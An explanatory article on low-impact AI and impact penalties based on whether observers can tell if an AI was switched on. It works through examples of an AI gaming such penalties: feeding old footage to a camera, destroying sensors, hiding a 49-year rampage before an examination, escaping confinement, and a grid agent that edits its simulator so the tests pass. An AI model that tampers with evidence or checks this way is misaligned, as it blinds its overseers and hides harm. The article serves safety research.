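# Impact penalties based on observational distinguishability, and the incentive to blind the observers

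## Low-impact AI and the comparison with a world without it

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's objective and that grows with how much the system changes the world. Researchers developed the idea in the 2010s as a safeguard for systems far more capable than people. The penalty should lead a system to finish its task and otherwise leave things alone. One family of proposals compares the world containing the AI with a world in which the AI was never turned on, and sets the penalty by how well observers could tell the two apart using cameras, records or witnesses. An AI with small effects leaves little evidence and receives a small penalty, but an AI with large effects can also receive a small penalty if it destroys or fakes the evidence.

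### Why penalise impact instead of listing harms

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with three goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, and cure a person's cancer. A weak system will probably pursue them as its owners intend, for example by improving a production line or looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful system could satisfy the same goals, as written, by turning the Earth's resources into paperclips, shutting down the internet to stop spam, or killing the patient along with the cancer cells.

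The standard fix is to add prohibitions to the goal: don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't make people unhappy. The list has to grow as the system becomes more powerful, because a more powerful system can affect more things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. Designers who anticipate this can give the robot a negative reward for breaking the vase, but that doesn't protect anything else in its path.

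Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information that designers must put into a fixed, outcome-based objective if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must name. They must name many because any particular one may prove unattainable. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs, the paper suggests terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. In its main example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch either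 trick once they knew of it, but there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the objective carries no information about the agent's environment beyond what the designers' preferences already imply. That assumption does not hold for an impact penalty, because the AI works out the comparison world from its own knowledge of its surroundings. But the theorem does not show that an impact penalty would do better, or that it would make the objective safe.

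The case for low-impact AI is that "change less" may be easier to specify than "do nothing bad". *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, suggests that having fewer side effects might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas "bad" and "important" depend on the full complexity of human values. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people agree about impact more readily than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good, but both would have called it impactful. Designers can also err on the side of overestimating an action's impact, since this makes the AI somewhat less useful but has little effect on safety.

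Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on several impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what humans care about. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Designers therefore still have to judge what matters, if only when choosing what to measure, though less than they would in listing harms.

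Lists of forbidden actions are still useful where designers can check for those actions directly. In experiments reported in *RLVP* (2026), penalising specific, verifiable actions cut an agent's destructive actions by a factor of six compared with training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, combines the two approaches by instructing the assistant to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and giving examples such as sending emails, deleting files and spending money.

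### The objective and its weight

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form of a low-impact objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, such as making paperclips, and R is the impact penalty. μ (mu) is how many units of task score it takes to offset one unit of impact. The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected U.

They require u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. If every extra paperclip added a point, a plan yielding a trillion of them could outweigh almost any penalty. Suppose instead that u runs from 0 to 1 and that the AI can always do nothing, which makes both u and μR zero. Any plan it prefers to doing nothing must then have μR below 1, as a commenter pointed out under Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Raising μ to 10 rules out every plan with an R above 0.1.

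In a post of 2013, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong gives the AI a score of 1 if it builds at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, and sorts its plans into three kinds. Invented numbers show how μ selects among them:

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.001 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Build a paperclip and stop | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.990 | **0.97** | −1.01 |
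| Seize the world's industry to make certain | 1.00 | 0.90 | **0.999** | 0.10 | −89 |

At the lowest weight, the AI seizes the world's industry to gain one percentage point of certainty, and at the highest it does nothing. It chooses the modest plan for any μ between about 0.011 and 49.5. This wide range depends entirely on the modest plan having a small R. If people notice the paperclip, write about it and change their plans for AI because of it, the plan's R might rise to 0.90 as well. The AI would then never choose the modest plan. It would take over if μ were below about 1.1 and do nothing if μ were higher.

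Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the central weakness of tuning μ by hand. An obvious procedure is to start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps, and that the next step might then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not recognise the dangerous range when they reach it, since some harms arrive late and only the AI may foresee them.

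Current language-model agents show a milder version of the trade-off. In an experiment reported in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents decided whether to grant favours that could damage an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm rate on the trap requests from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty is easier to aim than R because it targeted a named harm, yet it still made agents somewhat less cooperative.

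### A world in which the signal failed

To measure change, the AI needs a baseline, a world to compare against. The starting state of the world is a poor baseline because other people and natural processes keep changing things, and an AI penalised for any departure from that state would have a reason to stop them. Designers can instead compare with what would happen if the AI did nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests using a robot that stands still as the comparison, and inaction remains the usual choice in this literature, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). But inaction causes problems in some cases. Naiff and Goel point out that a self-driving car that stops acting halfway round a bend will crash.

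Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on as the point of comparison. But the AI making the comparison is running, so it would have to invent an explanation for its absence, and the penalty might depend on that explanation. Armstrong had already written in 2013 that asking a working AI to imagine its own absence was "asking for trouble".

Their solution is to make the AI's absence a real possibility. The designers send the signal that turns the AI on along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and not-X is the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. Both are ordinary physical events with probabilities above zero, so the AI can estimate what the world is likely to be like given each of them.

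The designers can make the failure as rare as they like. Suppose the gas blocks the signal one time in a million, and the probability that the signal fails and there is a stain on the floor this evening is one in ten million. The probability of a stain given not-X is then one in ten million divided by one in a million, or 10%. Making the failure a thousand times rarer divides both numbers by a thousand, so the probability of a stain given not-X is still 10%.

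In a 2012 version of the device, Armstrong imagined a master AI that writes the code for a second, "disciple" AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases the code. In the 2013 version, the chance of erasure was 50%. The 2015 version drops the disciple, and the random event can instead stop the AI itself from being switched on.

If the signal fails, the engineers will probably notice and try again, so the real not-X world may soon contain a running AI after all. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this problem and refer to possible fixes elsewhere. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box for an unusual purpose, which is to stop people from seeing that it is active. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from what the AI decides to do, not from the fact that it is running.

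### Observers, readings and two ways to compare them

Once X and not-X are defined, the penalty R can depend on how well evidence distinguishes them. An **observer** is any person, instrument, record or hypothetical examiner whose readings are used to calculate the penalty. A **reading** is what the observer reports, including a blank or missing report if the penalty's definition counts it.

In a simple example, a robot carries the coffee in an office and a ceiling camera watches the floor. The camera is the observer, and at the end of the day it reads either "stain" or "clean". If the robot is on, it hurries, and the camera shows a stain with probability 0.30. If the signal failed and the robot is off, people carry their own coffee and the probability is 0.10.

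| Reading | Probability given X | Probability given not-X | Likelihood ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The **likelihood ratio** of a reading is its probability given X divided by its probability given not-X. A stain is three times as likely with the robot on as with it off. Someone who began with even odds that the robot was on should raise the probability to 75% after seeing a stain, or lower it to about 44% after seeing a clean floor. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

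The **total variation distance**, D, combines the differences in probability for all of the observer's readings into one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, here half of 0.20 + 0.20, or 0.20. It ranges from 0, when the readings have the same probabilities in both worlds, to 1, when no reading could occur in both. If a fair coin decided whether the robot came on, the best strategy for guessing the result from one camera reading would be right with probability ½ + D/2, which is 60% here, compared with 50% for guessing without the reading.

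The two measures can give very different results. An alarm that sounds with probability one in a thousand given X and one in a million given not-X has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so hearing it is strong evidence for X. Its D is only about 0.001, because it almost never sounds. Armstrong and Levinstein use ratios in one of their penalties, while the 2013 post adds up absolute differences in probability, which gives twice D when the weights are equal.

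Armstrong and Levinstein also ask that R be able to grow without limit, but a penalty equal to D cannot. The most an AI can lose is μ. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is below 1, a plan that achieves the full task score beats doing nothing even when every observer can tell that the AI was on.

### The robot and the camera

The AI forecasts the readings for each plan in each of the two worlds and computes the penalty R from those forecasts, so nobody has to collect the actual readings. Anything that changes the forecast readings therefore changes the penalty.

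Suppose R is the camera's D and μ is 2. Hurrying delivers all the coffee, so u is 1. D is 0.20, which makes U 0.60. Walking carefully delivers less, say u = 0.80, but cuts the probability of a stain to 0.12. D falls to 0.02 and U rises to 0.76, so the penalty makes walking carefully the better choice, as intended.

If the robot can reach the camera, it can hurry as before and feed the camera old footage, chosen so that a stain appears with probability 0.10, just as it would with the robot off. D is then 0 and U is 1, the best score of the three, but the real floor is stained as often as when the robot hurried without tampering. A cruder trick, such as covering the lens, could score worse because a black picture is unusual.

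One commenter on the 2013 post predicted that the AI would demolish or subvert nearby sensors so that nobody learned of its paperclip, and thought this "pretty innocuous" as failures go. Arbital's version has an AI that paints every car pink and then obscures people's vision so that they don't notice. The commenter was right about a single paperclip, but the robot's calculation doesn't include the size of the spill, so with old footage on the screen, D would be 0 for a flooded building too.

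## Measuring impact by whether evidence reveals the AI

The ceiling camera in the coffee example is a weak observer because it covers one floor and gives one of two readings. Between 2012 and 2015, Armstrong proposed penalties that use far more evidence, from billions of measurements around the world to the position of every particle 50 years from now. The proposals differ in which data they use and how they turn two sets of probabilities into one number.

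### Comparing long lists of measurements

The most direct way to compare X with not-X would be to list every possible complete state of the world, find the probability of each given X and given not-X, and add up the differences. *The mathematics of reduced impact* explains that this fails because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Nearly all the probability given X falls on worlds with the AI, which have almost no probability given not-X, so D is close to 1 whatever the AI does.

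Armstrong's remedy is coarse graining, which means treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. His examples in 2012 included the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the price of tickets for travelling circuses. If W stands for a group of worlds that agree on all the variables, the penalty is

R = Σ |P(W | X) − P(W | not-X)|,

added up over all the groups. This is 2D, so it runs from 0 to 2.

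The AI has to estimate the two probabilities before subtracting them. Because weather is chaotic, it may be certain that switching it on will move a hurricane somewhere, yet have no idea where. An estimate of how far the two actual futures differ would therefore always be large. But the AI's probability of a hurricane in any particular place is the same given X as given not-X, so the hurricane adds nothing to R. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped with the post, defended this point in the comments with a simple model. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event flips the outcome, but if another event is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50%.

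One version of the measure in Naiff and Goel lacks this protection because it compares the values of the variables instead of their probabilities and takes the expected size of the largest gap. Suppose a share closes at 90 or 110 with equal probability whether or not the AI is on, and the prices in the two cases are independent. Armstrong's R is 0, but the two prices differ by 20 half the time, so the expected gap is 10 and the AI would be penalized for randomness it did not cause.

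Armstrong and Levinstein kept the coarse graining in 2015 but replaced the sum with a maximum. If V is the full list of values that the variables take, then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|,

where the maximum runs over all possible lists. They suggest millions or billions of variables, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The more varied the list, the harder it should be for an AI to gain great power without disturbing something on it. Designers have to leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, though the consumption of the whole county can stay if the AI's share disappears in the noise.

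The definitions of the variables can be loose. The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry static, but its signal would still sort worlds into groups.

Unlike the sum, the maximum can be tiny even when the evidence always reveals the AI. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million groups without the AI, and into any of a million different groups with it. The evidence would always reveal the AI, so D would be 1, but the largest single difference would be one in a million. With billions of variables, there are far more groups than that. The maximum is large only if the AI makes one particular group much more or less likely, as it might by steering the world towards a precise plan. An AI that wrecked the world unpredictably could therefore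 receive almost no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and the 2012 sum is one candidate.

### A slice of the future

In November 2013 Armstrong dropped the list of variables. His post *Reduced impact AI* starts from a sufficient condition for low impact. If a very thorough search of the world in 50 years' time finds no evidence for or against someone's existence, that person probably had a minute impact. He applies the same test to an AI, using all the data in a slice of the future made up of every point 50 years from now, thickened to one metre. Anything that gets from the present to a date 60 years ahead must cross this slice.

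S stands for the data in the slice, which are the positions and velocities of all its particles, with some noise added. B is background knowledge about the world before the AI came on. The penalty is

R = E′[ P(S | X, B) / P(S | not-X, B) ].

P gives the probabilities that an idealised reasoner with almost unlimited time and memory would assign. The AI cannot compute these, so it estimates them with its own limited reasoning, and E′ is the average it expects. The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected task score minus λR, where λ (lambda) has the same role as μ.

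The noise is essential because Armstrong assumes deterministic physics, in which a reasoner with perfect data could run events backwards and see whether the signal got through. He also gives the AI a private room, for the same purpose as the sealed box in the 2015 paper. The AI is mobile and has tools, but after an hour the designers overwrite its memory and give the room "a vigorous shake", so that the future may hold no trace of it.

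### What the expected ratio measures

The result of this formula depends on which readings the AI averages over. Since the AI is on, it naturally averages over the data it expects given X. For the hurrying coffee robot, the expected ratio is 0.30 × 3 for a stain plus 0.70 × 0.78 for a clean floor, or 1.44.

The penalty would be useless if it averaged the likelihood ratios using each reading's probability given not-X. The average would be 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.78, which is exactly 1 before rounding. It would also be 1 for almost any other plan, because a reading's probability given not-X times its likelihood ratio equals its probability given X, and those probabilities add up to 1.

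Write p for the probability of a reading given X and q for its probability given not-X. The average over readings given X is then

Σ p × (p/q) = Σ p²/q = 1 + χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (2022) defines it as the average of the squared ratio given q, minus 1. That is Σ q(p/q)² − 1, which gives the same result. Statisticians use χ² to prove that detection is impossible in some problems, so it suits a penalty on being detectable. The equation holds if the AI's forecasts agree with the probabilities inside the ratio.

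The table below compares this penalty with D. Each row gives the probabilities of one reading, which either occurs or does not.

| Reading | Given X | Given not-X | D | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain, robot hurries | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Stain, robot walks carefully | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.004 |
| Alarm that is rare without the AI | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| Alarm that is impossible without the AI | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | infinite |
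| Alarm that the AI prevents | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The expected ratio has no upper limit, which meets Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that R can keep growing. It also ranks plans differently from D. The rare alarm scores far lower than the hurrying robot's stains on D, but higher on the expected ratio.

The infinite entry arises when a reading is possible given X but impossible given not-X. *Group Testing* avoids this by requiring that everything possible under the first distribution also be possible under the second. For Armstrong's slice, the noise has to ensure that this requirement is met. If the data could establish with certainty whether X is true, every plan, including doing nothing, would have an infinite penalty, and the AI would have no basis for choosing between them. Armstrong and Levinstein encounter the same problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most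 common measure of this kind. It is infinite when they apply it to whole worlds, because X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other.

The last two rows have the same D but very different penalties. The penalty is infinite if the AI causes something that would never have happened, but almost zero if it prevents something that would occasionally have happened. A designer who wanted to treat the two cases alike would have to add a term for the inverse ratio.

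### A harmless program as the standard

Even a harmless computer gives off some radiation, so a thorough enough examiner might detect it, in which case demanding no evidence at all would be too strict. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, sets the standard by comparison with a machine nobody would worry about. He developed the idea with the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Two computers sit in similarly shielded rooms. One holds "clippy", an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The other holds "run-e", a simple program that calculates the digits of e and is soon deleted. A random process can stop either of them from coming on. A hypothetical superintelligence then samples data at random from the universe 50 years later. Clippy has reduced impact if the superintelligence would expect to need as much data to decide whether clippy was on as to decide whether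 run-e was on, where deciding means reaching a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1.

If clippy had filled the universe with paperclips, a few samples would be enough to reveal it. There would be paperclips everywhere, little unprocessed iron in the crusts of planets, and light carrying images of the factories. Armstrong uses likelihood ratios rather than the final probability that each machine was on, because the designers might not manage to give the two machines exactly the same chance of starting, and likelihood ratios don't depend on that chance.

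Suppose the coffee robot takes clippy's place and the camera takes one independent reading a day. Each reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, and the examiner stops when the total reaches the logarithm of 90, about 4.5. If the robot hurries, the total grows by about 0.154 a day on average, so the examiner would need about 30 days to detect it. If the robot walks carefully, the total grows by an average of 0.0021 a day, and detection would take about 2,100 days. If run-e took 2,000 days to detect, the careful robot would pass the test and the hurrying one would fail.

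Taken literally, "equal amounts" would also fail an AI that was harder to detect than run-e. Armstrong says clippy should leave no more evidence than run-e, so "at least as much data" fits this aim better. He also noticed that clippy could cheat by making run-e as easy to detect as itself.

### How much it matters whether the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how important it is to know whether the AI was turned on. The idea goes back to 2012, when *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested checking whether the AI changes the relative importance of other facts. For example, if nobody builds an AI in the coming year, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack the human mind, but it matters less if a superintelligence is trying to take over.

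The 2015 version uses a large collection of utility functions, which are rules that score how good a future is. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, not-X)|,

where u′ is any utility function in the collection and F is any set of facts compatible with both X and not-X. If learning that the AI is on changes the expected score very little, for every u′ and every F, the AI has a low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence choose the collection so that it probably includes whatever people care about. They exclude any utility function that depends directly on X.

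Conditioning on the facts in F prevents good and bad effects from cancelling out. Suppose a plan raises u′ by 10 on wet days and lowers it by 10 on dry days, and half of all days are wet. The average change is 0, but the change given that the day is wet is 10, so R is at least 10.

Unlike D, this penalty grows with the size of the harm. Suppose u′ counts the dry rooms in the office building. If the robot is certain to flood all 40 rooms, and they would otherwise have stayed dry, R is at least 40, even if the ceiling camera shows old footage. But multiplying a utility function by 1,000 makes its contribution to R 1,000 times larger without changing how it ranks futures, so designers would have to put all the functions on a common scale.

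### How much data an examiner needs

Armstrong and Levinstein's last evidence-based measure returns to the future slice. They begin with the difference

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | not-X, b)| ),

where g is an event in the slice and b is background information. Ideally this would be 0. Naiff and Goel adapt the measure to a single action, comparing taking the action with doing nothing, but they print it without the absolute-value bars. Positive and negative differences could then cancel out.

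An examiner with unlimited reasoning and the whole slice might always detect the AI, no matter how carefully it behaved. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give the examiner the data a little at a time. A small sample should expose an AI that has transformed the world, because it leaves traces almost everywhere, but an AI that has changed little leaves few traces.

The calculation starts with a fraction ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. The examiner receives that fraction of the slice's data, chosen at random and written g^ρ, and compares how probable the sample is given X and given not-X. The AI estimates the ratio it should expect for each ρ. R is the smallest ρ for which the expected ratio, in either direction, is above 10:

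R = min over ρ such that E′[ P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | not-X, b) ] > 10, or E′[ P(g^ρ | not-X, b) / P(g^ρ | X, b) ] > 10.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the threshold of 10 somewhat arbitrary. The sign of R is a more serious problem. R is the amount of data the examiner needs, so it rises as the AI becomes harder to detect. If the designers put R into U = u − μR as printed, the AI would score higher by leaving more evidence of itself. They have to invert R before using it as a penalty.

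How they invert it makes a large difference. Suppose the slice contains 10,000 independent readings from the office camera. Because the readings are independent, their expected ratios multiply, so after n readings of the hurrying robot the expected ratio is 1.444^n. It passes 10 at the seventh reading for the hurrying robot and at the 520th for the careful one.

| Plan | u | Readings needed | R as printed | 1 − R | 1/R |
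|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 1.0 | 7 | 0.0007 | 0.9993 | 1,429 |
| Walk carefully | 0.8 | 520 | 0.052 | 0.948 | 19 |

If the robot does nothing, the ratio never reaches 10, and the designers can set the penalty to 0. With 1 − R as the penalty, the two active plans have nearly the same penalty, so no value of μ makes the robot walk carefully. It hurries if μ is below about 1 and does nothing if μ is higher. With 1/R as the penalty, it walks carefully for any μ between about 0.00014 and 0.042.

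The two halves of the condition also need different averages. If the AI averages over the data it expects given X, the inverse ratio can never average more than 1, so the second half has no effect. Averaging the inverse ratio over the data expected given not-X fixes this and lets the measure capture what the AI prevents as well as what it causes.

An expected ratio can also pass 10 because of one very unlikely observation. For example, an alarm might sound with probability one in a thousand given X and one in a billion given not-X. A single reading then has an expected ratio of about 1,000, although 999 times out of 1,000 the alarm stays silent and the examiner learns almost nothing. The 2014 test is less sensitive to such cases because it measures how much data an examiner would expect to need before actually reaching the threshold.

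### Letting useful work through

A penalty on leaving evidence can also rule out work that people want done. *Reduced impact AI* gives the example of a comet heading for the Earth. Governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they need an AI to work out where to aim. If the AI supplies the right coordinates, the Earth will be inhabited in 50 years' time, and otherwise it may not be. This difference would be very easy to detect, so the penalty would discourage the AI from supplying them.

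Armstrong's solution is an output channel, a route through which the AI may affect the future without penalty. Here the channel is a wire that carries a message O, the coordinates. The penalty takes the message as given in both worlds:

R = E′[ P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not-X, Õ, B) ].

If the AI is off, the same wire connects to a noisy gas whose random fluctuations produce a message. Õ is the event that this message is exactly the one the AI would have sent. The comet is destroyed whether the message comes from the AI or the gas, so saving the Earth does not increase the ratio R. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers or starts building factories, the message alone does not explain those traces, so R rises.

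The gas is extremely unlikely to type anything useful. The probability that it types any particular 100-byte message at random is about one in 10^241. This does not affect the penalty directly, because the penalty is calculated as if the gas had typed the message. But Õ has to specify that the gas was responsible. Otherwise, anyone who saw perfect coordinates and knew that the signal had failed would think it more likely that a cosmic ray had switched the AI on than that the gas had typed them. Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with pointing this out. A commenter worried that the AI might still favour a strange explanation, such as aliens controlling the gas, and then minimise its impact on a world very different from the real one. The commenter suggested keeping messages very short, perhaps by asking for one bit at a time.

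Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same method to their other measures. For the coarse-grained measure, they compare P(V | X, O) with P(V | not-X, O), and a separate system sends a random message if the AI is off.

None of this makes the message safe. Another commenter on the 2013 post suggested that the AI could aim the laser so that part of the comet survived and destroyed a city. Armstrong agreed that the channel needs other safeguards and called it "the only unsafe part of the system". He suggested restricting the output to coordinates, and perhaps applying a reduced penalty to effects that pass through the channel. When a commenter asked why this was better than locking the AI in a box with one wire coming out, he conceded that there was little difference for the moment, but called his method "an epistemic boxing, not a physical one".

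The AI can do some work without a channel. For example, if a constant stream of paperclips passes through its room and nobody keeps careful count, the AI can add a few and nobody will be able to tell 50 years later.

In 2015 Armstrong and Levinstein added a way to let through a result instead of a message. Suppose the owners want stock market advice. They put a chatbot, a person or a random selector in the box as a substitute, so that advice comes out even if the AI is off. With no further change, the AI would have to imitate its substitute perfectly to avoid a penalty. The owners therefore promise to announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty then compares the two worlds given this announcement, so a world in which the AI's advice made them rich has to resemble one in which they got rich by luck.

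This works best if luck is a realistic possibility. Suppose the substitute picks one of 1,000 stocks at random, and A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others. The probability of A given not-X is then one in 1,000. The AI can make A far more likely, but the world that follows should look like an ordinary lucky one. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore call the AI a "probability pump." They warn against making A itself the AI's goal, since an AI could bring about the announcement without making anyone rich. The comparison world has no AI to do that, so A is good evidence of real success there. The penalty discourages the AI from departing from that world.

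Their last method has two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss because the other coordinate is missing, so each AI can give its own coordinate correctly and still count as having a low impact. But both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and meet. Each would then have to explain how the other could be standing there while switched off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

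## Whether an undetectable effect is a small effect

Penalties based on distinguishability assume that an effect nobody could detect is too small to worry about. Armstrong and Levinstein support this assumption with the example of a forgotten inhabitant of 19th-century London. Suppose a historian has a partial description of this person and searches everything that survives today for evidence that the person existed. If the historian cannot tell either way, Armstrong and Levinstein call this "a definitional example of low impact", because whatever the person did is lost in the noise of the world.

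The argument has three premises:

1. Large effects leave traces.
2. If an effect has left no traces, it has been lost in the noise of everything else that happened.
3. An effect that is lost in the noise is unimportant.

If all three are true, an AI that nobody can detect has done nothing important.

The person must be described with care, because too much detail can make the description impossible to check even if the person had a large effect. For example, nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but the murders were still important. The formal measures avoid this problem because they concern only whether X happened.

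### Harms that leave no record

Suppose the forgotten Londoner was a child who died in pain in a cellar, and no register records the birth or the death. The missing records suggest that the child's life and death had little influence on later events, but they are not evidence of how bad the death was for the child. "Impact" can mean how far an effect spreads or how much it matters, and the London example shows at most that the effect did not spread far.

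A powerful AI could cause such harms on a large scale. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that the AI could "simulate humans without restriction" during its hour in the private room. If simulated people can suffer, the AI could cause great suffering and receive almost no penalty, because nothing in the room would survive for an examiner to find 50 years later. Armstrong answered several of the commenter's other points but not this one.

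Armstrong and Levinstein's other kind of penalty compares expected scores on many utility functions. Unlike a search of later evidence, it could count this suffering if one of those functions counted the suffering as it happened.

### Harms that end before the search

The same commenter suggested that an AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last year putting everything back before the examination. Armstrong replied that this would be extraordinarily difficult. The AI would have to recreate the art and engineering that people would have produced in those 49 years, along with whole human societies with false memories. It would also have to replace the light that had already left the Earth. If it built mirrors around the solar system to catch that light, it would have to hide the mirrors.

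Armstrong proposed making the data more precise further from the Earth, where the AI would find it hardest to conceal what it had done. The commenter answered that the AI might let the comet break up into a cloud of dust that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe, and would then have to restore only the Earth. Armstrong called this "an interesting thought" and said he would consider it.

They also discussed examining a longer period, such as everything between 50 and 60 years from now. This would detect a burst of activity in those ten years, but not a harm that was over by year 49. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had suggested a stricter rule that bases the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment. An AI that seized the world and later restored it would then be penalised for the seizure.

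But checking every moment makes it harder for a harmless AI to pass. Armstrong chose a delay of 50 years so that traces of what happened in the room would have time to disappear, and an examiner who looked after a day might still find them. He thought the examination could come sooner if the room were destroyed more thoroughly. One commenter also saw a problem with checking very late moments, since the world in 100 million years will look very different if people make any use of the AI, even if all goes well. The largest deviation would then be high whatever the AI did, so the commenter suggested giving later times less weight.

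### Harmless changes that everyone notices

The London argument is an inference from missing evidence to low impact. Armstrong called undetectability a *sufficient* condition for low impact, so a detectable effect can also be small. A penalty on distinguishability makes no exception for such effects, because it applies to any evidence the AI leaves.

Arbital describes an AI that paints cars with ordinary pink paint, so that people gasp and ask what happened to their car. It classes this as a low impact, and a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant as a high one. But suppose an AI paints one car pink, and without the AI there was a one in a thousand chance that the car would be pink. A single photograph of the car then has a D of 0.999. Since D cannot exceed 1, also releasing radioactive material over a city could add at most 0.001 to the penalty.

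Measures based on how much data an examiner needs do better here, because a coat of paint affects very little of the world. This advantage shrinks if people talk about the car, photograph it and change their plans because of it. Designers could exempt everything that follows from the car being pink, but Arbital warns that this would allow too much. If the paint contained self-replicating nanomachines, their spread would also follow from the paint job. Separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones requires a judgement about what is good, which low-impact measures were supposed to avoid.

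Penalising harmless changes mostly makes an AI less useful, though it also gives the AI a reason to stop people from noticing the paint.

### The dispute over chaotic effects

Chaotic systems pose a difficulty for the premise that untraceable effects are lost in the noise, because tiny changes in them grow into large ones. The forgotten Londoner might have delayed a stranger in the street and so changed whom the stranger married. Some people alive today might then owe their existence to that delay, which would be a large effect that no evidence could trace to its cause.

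Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election. Their measures are therefore designed to detect changes that someone could predict from knowing that the AI was on.

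Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already argued about whether this works in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its chaotic effects. In his example, someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a program will ever halt. The oracle's answer, yes, makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

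Christiano replied that the sneeze may change which hurricanes occur without changing how probable a hurricane is. He models a hurricane as the XOR of a million events, meaning that it occurs if an odd number of them do. The sneeze is one of these events, and a fair coin toss among the others keeps the probability at 50% with or without the sneeze, so the oracle has no change in probability to cancel.

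The size of the effect depends on how much the AI knows about the other events. If its chance of being wrong about event i is pᵢ, and its errors are independent, then reversing one event changes its probability of a hurricane by

Π (1 − 2pᵢ),

multiplied over all the other events. If the AI has a 1% chance of being wrong about each of the other 999,999 events, the change is about 10^−8,774. If it has only a one in a million chance of being wrong about each of them, the change is about 0.135. An AI would therefore need almost perfect knowledge of almost every event before one sneeze made a noticeable difference. Christiano thought this "outlandish" for any realistic chaotic system. He added that a hurricane need not be an exact XOR for the argument to work, so long as it is sensitive enough to many different inputs.

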